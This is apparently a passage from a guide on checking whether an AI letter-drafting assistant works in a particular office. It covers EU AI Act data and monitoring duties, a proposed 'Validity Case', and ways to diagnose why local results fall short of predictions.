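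Article 10 deals with the setting most directly. It requires training and testing data to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends people to use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. This duty falls mainly on the provider, who may have a general type of office in mind. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them, but it doesn't require every office to run its own trial.

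These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Mukundan and colleagues go further and propose a "Validity Case", a document in which an institution states the claim behind a decision, its evidence and the limits of its use. The institution also states what it will do if the evidence fails, such as restrict the system to fewer tasks or review decisions already made. The manager should decide on these responses before the silent run, because she may find it easier to explain away a bad result after the office has paid for the licence.

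### Finding the reason for a local failure

If the assistant does worse than predicted, the manager should first check whether chance could explain the gap. If not, the pattern of results can suggest what went wrong:

- *The total score is low, but each type of letter scores as well as it did elsewhere.* The prediction assumed the wrong mix. Reweighting the old scores by the city's actual shares should reproduce the local score. She can then limit the assistant to the types it handles well.
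- *One type of letter scores low although the other offices used the same name for it.* The description is probably wrong. She can have someone regrade a few drafts by the other offices' rules. If the gap closes, the offices meant different things by "accurate". If it remains, she should read the letters to see whether "complex" means something different in the city.
- *The drafts score as predicted, but caseworkers settle no more cases correctly.* A support factor is probably missing. If the assistant helps on quiet days but not on busy ones, it is likely to be time to check. If faulty drafts go out even on quiet days, caseworkers may lack access to the file or the authority to reject a draft.
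- *The software records a review of every draft, but planted errors still get through.* "Review" may describe only a click on a button. The manager should watch what caseworkers do before they click.
- *The pilot succeeded and the rollout failed.* The pilot probably had a support factor that the rest of the office lacks, such as a second reader or enthusiastic volunteers. Bringing back the second reader for one randomly chosen team would test the first explanation.
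- *Results were good at first and then got worse.* If the drop is within every type of letter and began on the day of an update, the new version is the main suspect. If scores within each type are steady, the mix has changed. If the drafts are as good as before but caseworkers correct fewer of the faulty ones, they may have started to trust the assistant too much or have less time to check.
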